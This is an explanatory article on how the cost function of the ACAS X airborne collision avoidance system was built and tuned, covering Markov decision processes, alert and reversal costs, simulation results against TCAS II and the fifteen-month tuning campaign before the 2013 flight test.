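# How the cost function of the ACAS X collision avoidance system was designed and tuned

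## How ACAS X turns costs into advice to pilots

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tracks the aircraft around an airliner and tells its pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical rate when a collision threatens. It is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which regulators worldwide require on large passenger and cargo aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory was a leading designer. The standards body RTCA accepted the system in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

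ACAS X gives pilots the same instructions as TCAS II, on the same displays, but chooses them differently. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand. For ACAS X, they wrote a cost function, which assigns a high cost to a near collision and much lower costs to interrupting the pilots or changing the advice midway. A computer then calculated the average cost of every possible instruction in each of several million situations. The aircraft carries the resulting table and looks up the instruction with the lowest average cost once a second.

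### TCAS II and its hand-written rules

TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and estimates each one's range, bearing and altitude from the replies. Its first warning is a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, Traffic" that helps the pilots find the other aircraft (the intruder) by eye. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which gives the pilots a vertical rate to fly or avoid. From here on, "advisory" means a resolution advisory, and an "alert" is the issuing of one. No advisory calls for a turn. Airliners typically maneuver better vertically than horizontally, and a climb or descent leaves the route over the ground unchanged.

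*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes four groups of advisories, which ACAS X took over from TCAS II.

| Advisory | What the pilots do | Effect on the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend | Reach 1,500 ft/min, or 2,500 ft/min if the system asks for more | Disruptive: the aircraft leaves its present path |
| Level off | Bring the vertical rate to zero | Usually mild, since crews often meant to level off anyway |
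| Monitor vertical speed | Stay level, or keep the rate within 500, 1,000 or 2,000 ft/min | None: purely preventive |
| Maintain climb or descent | Keep a present rate above 1,500 ft/min | None: preventive |

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 distinct advisories, plus "clear of conflict", which means that no advisory is active. Pilots hear these words when an alert ends.

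Advice can change during an encounter. A strengthening is a change to a faster climb or descent in the same direction. A reversal is a change from climb to descend or the opposite. An altitude crossing is an advisory that takes the aircraft through the intruder's altitude. Holland and colleagues write that pilots find reversals surprising and possibly confusing, and that pilots are reluctant to climb toward an aircraft above them even when crossing is safest.

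The core TCAS II logic is simple enough to follow by hand, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) works through an example. The logic extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second delay for the pilot, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical room. In the example, it chooses to descend. It then projects four advisories of increasing strength: limit the climb to 500 ft/min, do not climb, descend at 1,500 ft/min, and descend at 2,500 ft/min. TCAS II gives the pilots the 1,500 ft/min descent because it is the weakest advisory that yields the required 400 ft of separation.

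In real encounters, aircraft do not always fly straight and pilots do not always respond in five seconds. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew had an advisory to climb but descended on a controller's instruction, while the other crew descended as TCAS advised. Reversing the second crew's advisory from descend to climb would have prevented the collision, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), but the logic of the time did not permit it. Engineers dealt with sensor noise, unusual pilot responses and multiple intruders by adding rules and parameters that interact with one another.

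In simulations cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both do and both crews respond. But changing TCAS is difficult, because a new threshold in one rule can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. Version 7.1 improved the reversal logic and replaced the spoken "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" with "Level-Off, Level-Off", according to the FAA's booklet on TCAS II. Holland and colleagues say that developing and validating this small set of changes took nearly six years. Few people could do the work. The FAA contractor Michael Castle told a safety forum in 2014 that "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode" (Rosenkrans 2014, *ACAS X*).

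### Finding the cheapest action

Lincoln Laboratory instead described the problem and let a computer derive the logic. It described the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for a series of choices under uncertainty. The model needs states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a cost for each action in each state. It is called "Markov" because it assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything that affects those probabilities.

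The ACAS X state for vertical advice has five variables: the intruder's altitude relative to one's own aircraft, the vertical rates of both aircraft, the time left until they come close horizontally, and the current advisory, including whether the pilot has begun to respond. Asmar (2013), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, describes a grid with about 15 million combinations of their values. Because the advisories affect only vertical motion, the designers could replace range, bearing and heading with the time remaining. With this simplification, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, needed 500 MB for a cost table that would otherwise have taken more than a terabyte.

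The actions are the advisories and the option of issuing none. Asmar's version of the model gives both aircraft small random vertical accelerations every second. After a first advisory, the pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond each second, for an average delay of five seconds. After an advisory that strengthens the first, the chance is one in four and the average delay is three seconds. The computer therefore weights fast and slow responses by how likely they are.

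The largest cost is for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Starting, strengthening or reversing an alert each has a far smaller cost. In the first table of 2011, the cost of an alert was one hundredth that of an NMAC. The system also gets a tiny credit for every second without an advisory, so that alerts end once they are no longer needed.

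Dynamic programming finds the cheapest action by starting at the end of the encounter and working backwards. At the moment of closest horizontal approach the cost is simple: the price of an NMAC if the aircraft are within 100 ft vertically, and zero if they are not. For every earlier second the computer applies the same formula:

$$J_k(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \, \min_{a'} J_{k-1}(s',a')$$

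Here $J_k(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ with $k$ steps to go, $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the next state will be $s'$. The minimum at the end means that the system will choose the action with the lowest expected total cost at each later step.

This example illustrates the formula with invented round numbers. Suppose an NMAC has a cost of 1,000 and an alert has a cost of 10. Two decisions remain, each between two actions, wait and climb. By the last decision, the aircraft will be either close in altitude or well apart.

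| At the last decision | Wait | Climb | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close in altitude | 20% risk of an NMAC: 200 | 1% risk plus the alert: 10 + 10 = 20 | Climb, at 20 |
| Well apart | 0.5% risk: 5 | 0.1% risk plus the alert: 1 + 10 = 11 | Wait, at 5 |

At the earlier decision, waiting has no immediate cost and leads to "close" with a probability of 30% and "apart" with 70%, so its expected cost is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5. Climbing immediately has a cost of 10 for the alert and leaves a 0.2% risk of an NMAC, which adds 2, for a total of 12. Waiting has the lower expected cost because the pilots can still get a climb advisory later if they need one. A calculation that ignored this later chance would give waiting an expected cost of 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 5 = 63.5, and the system would alert at once.

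Halving the cost of an alert to 5 changes the advice from "say nothing" to "climb now", even though the aircraft and the risks are the same. A late climb in the "close" case now costs 15, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8, compared with 7 for climbing immediately. Tuning the cost function has this kind of effect across millions of states at once, so the results of a new cost are hard to predict without computing them, though the computation is easy.

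Differences in expected cost can be just as small in the real table. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes a simulated head-on encounter in which the expected costs after 15 seconds were 0.012 for a descend advisory, 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for a climb advisory, on a scale where an NMAC cost 1. The logic issued the descend advisory, although 0.01 of its 0.012 was the cost of alerting. It strengthened the advisory eight seconds later, when the intruder leveled off, and the aircraft passed 396 ft apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS II advised a climb, reversed it after ten seconds and ended with 94 ft of vertical separation. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pilot who always responded on schedule, so it is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as evidence for ACAS X.

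Some of the optimized behavior surprised people who had spent years on TCAS. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the logic waits briefly until it is clearer which will end up above the other. TCAS II has no such delay. Early versions of ACAS X also gave no alert in the last five seconds before a collision, but only because the model assumed that pilots took exactly five seconds to respond, so a later alert would add a penalty without reducing the collision risk. The period without alerts shrinks when the model includes some pilots who respond faster.

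### Three ways to change the advice

In flight, the system estimates the current state from its sensors every second. Because the estimate is uncertain, it consists of several possible states, each with a weight. The system uses these weights to average each action's costs from the table, then chooses the action with the lowest average. A slide in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014) gives example costs of 0.8 for no alert, 0.9 for descend, 0.2 for climb and 0.1 for level off, so the pilots would hear "level off".

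If developers dislike that answer, they can intervene in three places, which Castle compared to knobs on a radio. One is the model of motion and pilot response, such as the size of the random accelerations or the spread of pilot delays. Another is the set of offline costs, the prices that go into the formula above. A change to either means computing a new table, which took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012. Manufacturers then load the new table and leave the code alone. (Ten minutes buys only a candidate. Finding out whether it is any good takes a large number of simulated encounters.)

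The third place is the set of online costs, which the aircraft adds to the looked-up values during flight. They are kept out of the table because it covers only five variables. Including a cost that depends on height above the ground, or on how long ago the last advisory ended, would require another variable and so a much larger table. Asmar lists the online costs in use in 2013. One discouraged changing an advisory within ten seconds of issuing it, and another discouraged a new alert within ten seconds of the last. If an intruder's own collision avoidance system had already chosen a direction, an infinite cost ruled out any advisory in that same direction.

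Infinite costs also prevented advisories near the ground. A descending aircraft received no advisories below 900 ft, and a climbing one received none until 1,100 ft. The gap between the two heights was meant to keep advisories from switching on and off repeatedly. Descend advisories stopped at 1,000 ft, and those for the strongest descents stopped at 1,450 ft.

A cost of this kind overrides the table, however high the computed risk of collision. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided at low altitude over the Potomac in Washington. According to FlightGlobal, Neal Suchy, the FAA's program manager for TCAS, told investigators that with their current inhibits, both TCAS and ACAS Xa (the version of ACAS X for large aircraft) would have given only a traffic alert. Retuning the offline costs could not have changed that.

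### Why alerts need a price

The standard safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 1 means the system doesn't change the risk, and a lower ratio is better. The NMACs that remain are either unresolved, meaning they happen with or without the system, or induced, meaning they happen only because of it. An advisory induces an NMAC if, for instance, it sends an aircraft into an intruder that would have passed clear. Suppose simulated encounters produce 1,000 NMACs without the system. With it, 30 of those still occur and 10 new ones appear. The risk ratio is 40/1,000, or 0.04, of which 0.01 comes from induced NMACs. Holland and colleagues note that developers give induced NMACs more attention. The measure uses near collisions because they are easier to simulate than actual ones. Katz and colleagues put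 the chance that an NMAC is a real collision below one in ten.

This measure does not penalize unnecessary alerts. "We could design a perfectly safe system that just alerted [pilots] all the time," Castle said at the 2014 forum, and in theory no two aircraft would ever come near each other. But a simulated risk ratio holds only if pilots respond as the simulation assumes, and people stop responding to a device that is usually wrong. With TCAS II, more than 80% of the alerts recorded in busy US terminal areas already came during normal operations. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, it alerted so frequently that pilots often switched off its resolution advisories and lost their protection, according to *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013). Unnecessary maneuvers are also dangerous in themselves,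 because an aircraft that leaves its assigned altitude to avoid another may come near a third.

Trust is not one of the model's five state variables, and the modeled pilot is as likely to obey the hundredth false alarm as the first. The alert cost therefore has to account for the way false alarms reduce pilots' trust. With that cost set at one hundredth of the cost of an NMAC, and ignoring smaller costs, an alert is worth issuing when it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. Nobody had measured this tradeoff in a cockpit, but pilots had flown with TCAS II for two decades. Holland and colleagues state that the developers required ACAS X to equal or beat TCAS II on every metric.

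## The first cost table and the effect of changing two of its numbers

The first cost function for the new logic had only two costs. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) set the cost of an NMAC at 1 and the cost of an alert at 0.1, a value they had "arbitrarily chosen". The logic could tell pilots to climb or descend but could not change its advice afterwards. In 500,000 simulated encounters with an intruder that had no collision avoidance system, it alerted in 13.1%, compared with 51.1% for TCAS II. It was also less safe, with a risk ratio of 0.136 against 0.055 for TCAS II, or about two and a half times as many NMACs.

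In one of these encounters, the intruder was climbing at about 1,800 ft/min, and the logic advised the pilots to descend below it. The intruder then leveled off, and the descent ended in an NMAC. TCAS II also advised a descent, but it strengthened the advisory in time. Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed the poor safety result partly to the lack of strengthenings and reversals, a motion model that ignored turns, and logic that treated sensor readings as exact. They also expected a lower alert cost to help, but left that for later tests.

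A year later, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos let the logic strengthen, weaken and reverse its advisories, so they needed to assign costs to the disruptive changes. Their cost table has five numbers.

| Event | Cost | What the number implies, other costs aside |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 | The unit for all the other costs |
| Alert | 0.01 | Pays if it cuts the probability of an NMAC by more than 1 percentage point |
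| Strengthening | 0.009 | Pays if it cuts that probability by more than 0.9 points |
| Reversal | 0.01 | Pays if it cuts that probability by more than 1 point |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 | 100 such seconds are worth one alert |

They reason that an alert should cost much less than an NMAC, and that a strengthening should cost less than a reversal because the maneuver is less severe. The negative cost, which they call the clear-of-conflict reward, makes the logic more likely to end alerts. Beyond this ordering, they describe the values as "chosen somewhat arbitrarily". That was good enough for a first test of the method, but it means that 0.01 did not come from any study of pilots or past alerts.

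### Reading the prices as probabilities

Because an NMAC has a cost of 1, each of the other costs can also be read as a change in the probability of an NMAC. At the 2010 alert cost of 0.1, an alert had to lower that probability by at least ten percentage points to be worth issuing, which probably explains much of that logic's failure to alert. The 2011 cost reduced the threshold to one percentage point.

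The reward for a single second is tiny, but over the roughly 40 seconds that the logic plans ahead, it adds up to at most about 0.004, or 40% of the cost of an alert.

The thresholds in the table compare an alert with no alert at all. In flight, the choice is usually between alerting now and waiting another second, and the expected costs are closer together. In the head-on encounter described earlier, they were 0.012 for a descend advisory, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb advisory. Both advisories include 0.01 for the alert itself. The rest, 0.002 for the descent and 0.010 for the climb, is the expected cost of everything that might follow (an NMAC, a strengthening or a reversal), minus the reward for the seconds after the alert ends. Without the alert's own cost, the expected cost of climbing was about five times that of descending.

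The 0.013 for no advisory includes the likely cost of an alert a few seconds later, so it does not mean a 1.3% risk of an NMAC. The cost of an immediate descent was lower by about 0.001, which is a tenth of the cost of an alert, or ten seconds of the reward. A modest change in the alert cost or the reward could have made the advisory come earlier or later.

### The two numbers that changed

The cost of a strengthening stayed at 0.009 and the cost of a reversal at 0.01 in all the 2011 tests. The alert cost and the reward each varied by a factor of 100 or more.

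| Test | Alert cost | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|
| The 2010 logic | 0.1 | None |
| Head-on encounters | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Robustness to errors in the model | 0.01 or 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Encounters in three dimensions | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Pilots with variable delays | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Noisy sensors | 0.001 or 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Two aircraft that both carry the new logic | 0.001 | None |
| Two intruders | 0.001 | 0.0001 or none |

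Two conference papers drew on the same work. One, by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, used the three-dimensional values. The other, *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, used the values for pilots with variable delays.

Lowering the alert cost to 0.001 affects the number of alerts, but it also makes a strengthening cost nine times as much as the alert before it, and a reversal ten times as much. This favors logic that alerts readily and then avoids changing its advice. The reward also becomes ten times larger relative to the cost of an alert.

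### Sweeping the alert cost from 0 to 1

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the alert cost from 0 to 1 and held the other costs fixed. For each value, they computed a new table, which took less than a minute, and simulated 100,000 head-on encounters. They plotted each value as a point on a graph, with the share of encounters that had an alert on the horizontal axis and the share that ended without an NMAC on the vertical axis. They call the resulting curve a safety curve.

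At one end of the curve, where the alert cost is 1, an alert carries the same penalty as the NMAC it might prevent, so the logic never alerts. About 87% of the encounters still end without an NMAC, because only about 13% would bring the aircraft within 100 ft vertically. At the other end, where the alert cost is close to 0, the logic alerts in almost every encounter and almost none end in an NMAC.

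Each point in between has the lowest NMAC rate possible at its alert rate, at least when the cost function contains only NMACs and alerts. Kochenderfer and colleagues proved this in 2010. If some other logic had the same alert rate and fewer NMACs, its total cost would be lower, and dynamic programming would have found it instead. The proof assumes that the model is right and that the grid of states is fine enough. Their own grid was too coarse in one set of tests, where the optimized logic never got its NMAC rate below 0.6%, while simpler rules that alerted above a fixed probability of collision reached zero.

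Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos produced the curve for TCAS II by changing the altitude of the encounters, because TCAS II has no alert cost to vary but alerts earlier and more aggressively at high altitude. The optimized logic could match or exceed the safety of TCAS II with far fewer alerts.

Designers can also use the safety curve to choose the alert cost. The 2010 report had already noted that they may find it hard to think in relative costs. With the curve, they can instead set a required level of safety and find the alert cost that meets it with the fewest alerts, or set the highest alert rate they will accept and find the safest logic within it.

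However, the curve varies only one cost and holds the other four fixed, and it does not show how often the logic strengthens or reverses an advisory, or how long alerts last. With 100,000 encounters per point, it also cannot distinguish an NMAC rate of three in a million from zero, and the logic's rate was already in that range. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore ran one million head-on encounters with the original alert cost of 0.01.

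| Events in one million head-on encounters | Optimized logic | TCAS II |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs | 3 | 169 |
| Alerts | 690,406 | 994,317 |
| Strengthenings | 92,946 | 40,470 |
| Reversals | 9,569 | 197,315 |

The optimized logic had about one fiftieth as many NMACs as TCAS II and 31% fewer alerts. It strengthened its advisories more than twice as often as TCAS II and reversed them about one twentieth as often. Strengthening and reversing had almost the same cost, so the costs alone can hardly explain why the logic strengthened advisories ten times as often as it reversed them. More likely, a stronger maneuver in the same direction worked better in most of these encounters.

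The test favored the optimized logic because sensors were perfect, pilots always responded on schedule, and the aircraft moved exactly as assumed in the optimization. It was also difficult for TCAS II, which reversed its advice in about 20% of the encounters with an alert, compared with about 1% in monitoring data from 2008 onward cited by Kochenderfer and colleagues. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos call the model a stress test and warn against using it to estimate performance in real airspace.

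### A tenfold increase in the alert cost

They next tested the logic on encounters from a different model, in which aircraft change their speed, turn rate and vertical rate in patterns learned from nine months of US radar recordings. They also tried a more cautious form of optimization, called robust dynamic programming. It calculates the expected cost of each action under three versions of the motion model, with vertical accelerations that typically vary by 4, 6 or 8 ft/s². It then chooses the action whose highest expected cost across the three versions is lowest.

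| Logic | Alert cost | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | (none) | 1,130 | 92.9% |
| Optimized for one model | 0.01 | 88 | 93.2% |
| Robust | 0.01 | 30 | 96.3% |
| Robust | 0.1 | 290 | 83.1% |

Robust optimization, which plans for the worst of three models, cut near mid-air collisions (NMACs) by two thirds and raised the alert rate by three percentage points, without changing any of the costs. Lowering the cost of an alert has much the same effect.

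Raising the alert cost from 0.01 to 0.1 then removed 13,200 alerts per 100,000 encounters and added about 260 NMACs, or one more NMAC for every 51 alerts avoided. At an alert cost of 0.01, one NMAC counts as much as 100 alerts, so accepting an extra NMAC to avoid only 51 alerts is a bad trade. At 0.1, one NMAC counts as much as ten alerts, and the same trade is a good one. The optimized logic therefore behaved as the cost table implied in both cases, even on encounters it had not been designed for. Dynamic programming cannot determine which trade is right for an airline passenger.

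Even at the higher alert cost, the robust logic had fewer NMACs and fewer alerts than TCAS II. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe the potential safety gain as an order of magnitude, but the figures for an alert cost of 0.1 give a factor of about four.

Such comparisons are valid only within one test. TCAS II alerted in 93% of these encounters, but in about 50% of those in a later test that used the same radar-based model. The later test was more realistic because it added errors like those of real TCAS sensors. With an alert cost of 0.01 and the reward cut to 0.000001, the optimized logic had about half the NMACs of TCAS II (7 per 100,000 encounters, against 14) and alerted in 20% of encounters.

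The optimized logic had a weakness in the same test: it often strengthened its advisories, calling for a steeper climb or descent. It did so in 10.7% of encounters, compared with 1.2% for TCAS II, and more than half of its alerts were strengthened. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer found a smaller excess over TCAS II in their own tests and replied that the rate "can be reduced by adjusting costs". Nobody had yet tried this, and strengthenings became a recurring problem in later tuning.

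### The reward for silence

The clear-of-conflict reward had a visible effect in encounters with two intruders, although it looks like the least important number in the table. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested these encounters with a reward of 0.0001 per second and with no reward, keeping all other settings the same.

Encounters with two intruders need an extra step because the cost table covers only one intruder at a time. The logic looks up the cost of each action against each intruder separately. Under the guaranteed-cost method, it keeps the higher of the two costs for each action, then chooses the action for which this figure is lowest. The results below are from 500,000 encounters, run with perfect sensors, in which neither intruder had a collision avoidance system.

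| Average over all encounters | Reward of 0.0001 | No reward | TCAS II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an NMAC | 0.00114 | 0.00085 | 0.00294 |
| Probability of an alert | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.747 |
| Probability of a strengthening | 0.140 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Probability of a reversal | 0.0074 | 0.0074 | 0.0055 |
| Number of advisory changes | 1.42 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| Time with an advisory displayed | 11.4 s | 14.9 s | 19.2 s |

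As intended, the reward shortened the average time that pilots had an advisory on the display, from 14.9 seconds to 11.4. But the probability of a strengthening nearly tripled, and the probability of an NMAC rose by a third. In 500,000 encounters, that is an increase from about 430 NMACs to about 570, which is too large to be explained by chance. Hardly any encounters became free of alerts. The logic also changed its advice more often than TCAS II did, although in other tests one of the logic's advantages had been that it made fewer changes.

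Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos report the tradeoff without explaining its cause. The values in the cost table suggest a possible explanation, though they did not test it. The alert cost in these encounters was 0.001, and ten seconds without an advisory earned a reward of the same size. The logic could therefore end an alert early, collect the reward and alert again if the danger returned. Counting only these two terms, a pause of more than ten seconds produced a net gain even if a second alert was certain. A shorter pause was enough if a second alert was merely possible.

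A pause in the alert also wastes time. In the model, pilots stop maneuvering as soon as they hear "clear of conflict" and respond to a new alert only after another five-second delay. By then the aircraft are closer together, and an ordinary climb or descent may no longer be enough. The logic then has to strengthen the advisory, even though the penalty for doing so is nine times that for an alert, and sometimes this comes too late. The reward also encourages delaying the first alert, which would have similar results.

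The number of advisory changes, which appears to include the first advisory of an encounter, supports the idea of interrupted alerts. Without the reward, the probabilities of an alert, a strengthening and a reversal add up to 0.68, which nearly accounts for the 0.71 changes per encounter. With the reward, they add up to 0.75, but there were 1.42 changes per encounter. The extra changes, about two for every three encounters, could be repeated alerts or advisories that weakened and then strengthened again. The published figures are not detailed enough to distinguish between the two.

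The reward had a similar effect when sensor errors were added. It shortened the average display time from 18.5 to 11.8 seconds but raised the probability of a strengthening from 0.09 to 0.26 and that of an NMAC from 0.0014 to 0.0020. A second way of combining the intruders, which adds their costs, showed the same pattern with and without sensor errors.

Still, all of these encounters had two intruders, which is rare in practice. A second intruder may become a threat just after the first has passed, so the logic has more occasions to stop an alert and start another than it would with one intruder. The low alert cost probably mattered as well. At the original alert cost of 0.01, a pause would have to last 100 seconds for its rewards to offset a second alert that was certain to follow, which is longer than the logic plans ahead. The reward of 0.0001 may have been fairly harmless in the table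 it was chosen for, and become a problem only when the alert cost was cut and the reward was left unchanged.

A much smaller reward could still do the original job. If the danger is over, continuing the advisory and ending it both cost nothing, and any credit at all is enough to break the tie. At 0.000001 per second, 40 seconds of silence earn only 4% of the price of even the cheapest alert. (The timing of "clear of conflict" caused trouble again in later tuning, in an encounter replayed from recordings.)

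The method that adds the costs of two intruders unintentionally doubles the alert cost in effect, because it counts the same alert once for each intruder. With the reward and perfect sensors, this lowered the probability of an alert from 0.61 to 0.55 and raised the probability of an NMAC from 0.00114 to 0.00154. Richard Williams of Lincoln Laboratory proposed a correction that adds the collision costs but counts the alert cost only once.

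### Behavior that came from the model

Some of the system's early behavior had little to do with the costs. The clearest example is that it issued no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision. This happened because the modeled pilot always took five seconds to respond, so lowering the cost of alerts would not have helped.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's model ended each encounter when the aircraft came within 500 ft horizontally. Head-on traffic is that close for only about a second, but two aircraft on nearly parallel courses can stay that close for much longer, and one may drift up or down into the other. The model had already ended such an encounter, so an advisory would have brought no benefit. A change that the two researchers made for another reason removed this gap.

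Their remedy, terminal cycling, keeps the encounter going for a few more seconds. Normally the computer works backwards from the cost at the end of the encounter, $C(s)$. With terminal cycles, it first sets $J_0(s) = C(s)$ and then repeats this update a chosen number of times:

$$J_0(s) \leftarrow \min_a \left[ C(s) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, J_0(s') \right]$$

Each repetition adds one second in which the aircraft are close horizontally and can still climb, descend or drift. The computer then works back through the approach as before. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used five repetitions to match the pilot's usual delay of five seconds. The region in which the logic alerts now extended to the moment of horizontal conflict. An alert three seconds before that moment takes effect two seconds after it, when it could still prevent a collision in the new model.

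The remedy also changed the cost function slightly. Each further second within 100 ft now adds another 1, so two aircraft that stay that close through all five cycles incur the cost of an NMAC six times. The table still lists that cost as 1, but the effective cost is higher in slow encounters.

Assumptions about when pilots respond had larger effects. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer optimized one logic for pilots who respond after exactly five seconds and another for pilots who have a one-in-six chance of starting to respond each second. They tested both logics with both kinds of pilot in 500,000 encounters from the radar-based model.

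| NMACs per million encounters | Pilots with fixed delays | Pilots with variable delays |
|---|---|---|
| Logic optimized for fixed delays | 58 | 140 |
| Logic optimized for variable delays | 59 | 72 |
| TCAS II | 113 | 269 |

Planning for variable pilots roughly halved the number of NMACs when pilots were variable, and barely reduced safety when they responded on time. The alert rate rose from 11.5% to 12.9%. This is a far better trade-off between safety and alert rate than any found in the sweep of the alert cost.

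Whether strengthening an advisory was worth its cost also depended on the pilot model. In one version of the variable model, a pilot who receives a stronger advisory has a three-in-four chance of temporarily ignoring all advisories, including the descend advisory already in effect. In another version, the pilot continues the old maneuver until starting the new one. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer plotted the best action under each version for two level aircraft with a descend advisory in effect, using a strengthening cost of 0.009 for both. In the first version, the logic never strengthened the advisory, because doing so risked interrupting the descent. In the second, it strengthened the advisory in part of the plot.

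Better prediction of horizontal motion reduced alerts the most. TCAS II estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to the intruder by the closing speed. A logic that used this estimate alerted in 939,745 of one million three-dimensional encounters and had one NMAC. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos replaced the estimate with a table of probabilities for when, if ever, the aircraft would come within 500 ft horizontally. With the same costs, the logic then alerted in 540,113 encounters and had two NMACs. Many of the earlier alerts had been for aircraft that would have passed each other at a safe horizontal distance.

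This result assumed perfect sensors, but the more detailed prediction relies on the intruder's bearing, which TCAS sensors measure poorly. In the radar-based encounters with sensor errors, the more detailed prediction still cut the alert rate from 39% to 20%. But it also doubled the NMACs, from 3.4 to 7.0 per 100,000 encounters, a drawback that had barely appeared in the simpler test.

When Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos increased the random vertical accelerations assumed in the optimization, the logic alerted more often and had fewer NMACs. Lowering the alert cost has the same two effects. An alert rate that seems too high may therefore come from a low alert cost, a model that assumes too much random acceleration, or a crude estimate of where the other aircraft is going. Raising the alert cost will reduce the alert rate in all three cases, but in the last two it suppresses useful alerts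 along with unnecessary ones.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos advised lowering the alert cost for aircraft with less accurate sensors to keep the level of safety from falling. An unnecessary alert is just as much of a nuisance to pilots whose sensors are poor, so under this advice the alert cost both measures that nuisance and compensates for errors elsewhere in the system.

They did not propose final values. They warned that reducing the number of strengthenings would mean more alerts, more reversals or less safety, and they left the choice of trade-off to the people who had developed TCAS.

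## The fifteen-month tuning campaign before the 2013 flight test

The 2011 tests mainly measured how often near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and alerts occurred. Pilots and controllers would also care about when an alert came, how long it lasted and whether the advice made sense in ordinary traffic. Holland and colleagues describe how engineers at Lincoln Laboratory and other organizations spent fifteen months adjusting the cost function to meet these concerns. By comparison, the last small revision of TCAS II had taken nearly six years. The engineers worked in nine rounds, each of which produced a numbered version of the logic called a run. The FAA used run 9 for its first flight test of ACAS X, planned for August 2013.

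### One round of tuning

Each round followed the same steps.

1. The tuning team sets the costs, and the computer calculates a new table by dynamic programming.
2. Analysts simulate the new logic and TCAS II on identical encounters, with the same sensor errors and the same model of pilot response.
3. They compare the two systems on every metric and list the areas in which ACAS X is acceptable or deficient.
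4. Experts describe the behavior they want instead and rank these requests. Some are target rates, and others are as general as "fewer reversals".
5. The tuning team works out which cost terms affect each deficiency.
6. It changes those terms, by hand or with an automated search, until the problem seems to be solved. If no existing term captures the behavior, it adds a new one.
7. The analysts run the full set of simulations again, and the next round begins.

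Computing the table took about ten minutes, so nearly all of the fifteen months went into the other steps. Katz and colleagues single out the burden of repeating the simulations after every change to the logic.

Step 5 requires the most judgment because the same deficiency can have different causes. Too many alerts may mean that the alert cost is too low, but in the 2011 tests, assuming larger random accelerations had also produced too many alerts. Over the campaign, the team raised the costs of alerts and reversals, added a cost that depends on how far an advisory departs from the aircraft's current vertical rate, and put an infinite cost on a second reversal. Holland and colleagues published the direction of these changes but not the new values.

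The FAA had hoped for a simpler process than the one used for TCAS, in which engineers wrote, simulated and rewrote rules. Castle (2012), in *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, expected optimization to replace that cycle with "a more linear process". In practice the cycle remained, but the engineers revised costs instead of rules. Castle also wanted evidence that small changes in the costs would not greatly change the system's safety, which would matter if the FAA ever retuned it in service.

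### Which metrics have a price

The team judged each run on three groups of metrics. Safety metrics measure how well the logic prevents NMACs. Operational suitability metrics measure how much it disturbs normal traffic. Pilot acceptability metrics cover advice that pilots may misunderstand or distrust. Only some of the metrics in these groups have a counterpart in the cost function.

| Group | Metric | Counterpart in the cost function |
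|---|---|---|
| Safety | Risk ratio | Cost of an NMAC |
| Safety | NMACs induced by the system | None: every NMAC has the same cost |
| Operational suitability | Alerts in encounters without danger | Alert cost, which also applies to necessary alerts |
| Operational suitability | Disruptive alerts | Cost based on the change in vertical rate, added during the campaign |
| Operational suitability | Alerts by airport, airspace and type of operator | None |
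| Pilot acceptability | Reversals | Reversal cost |
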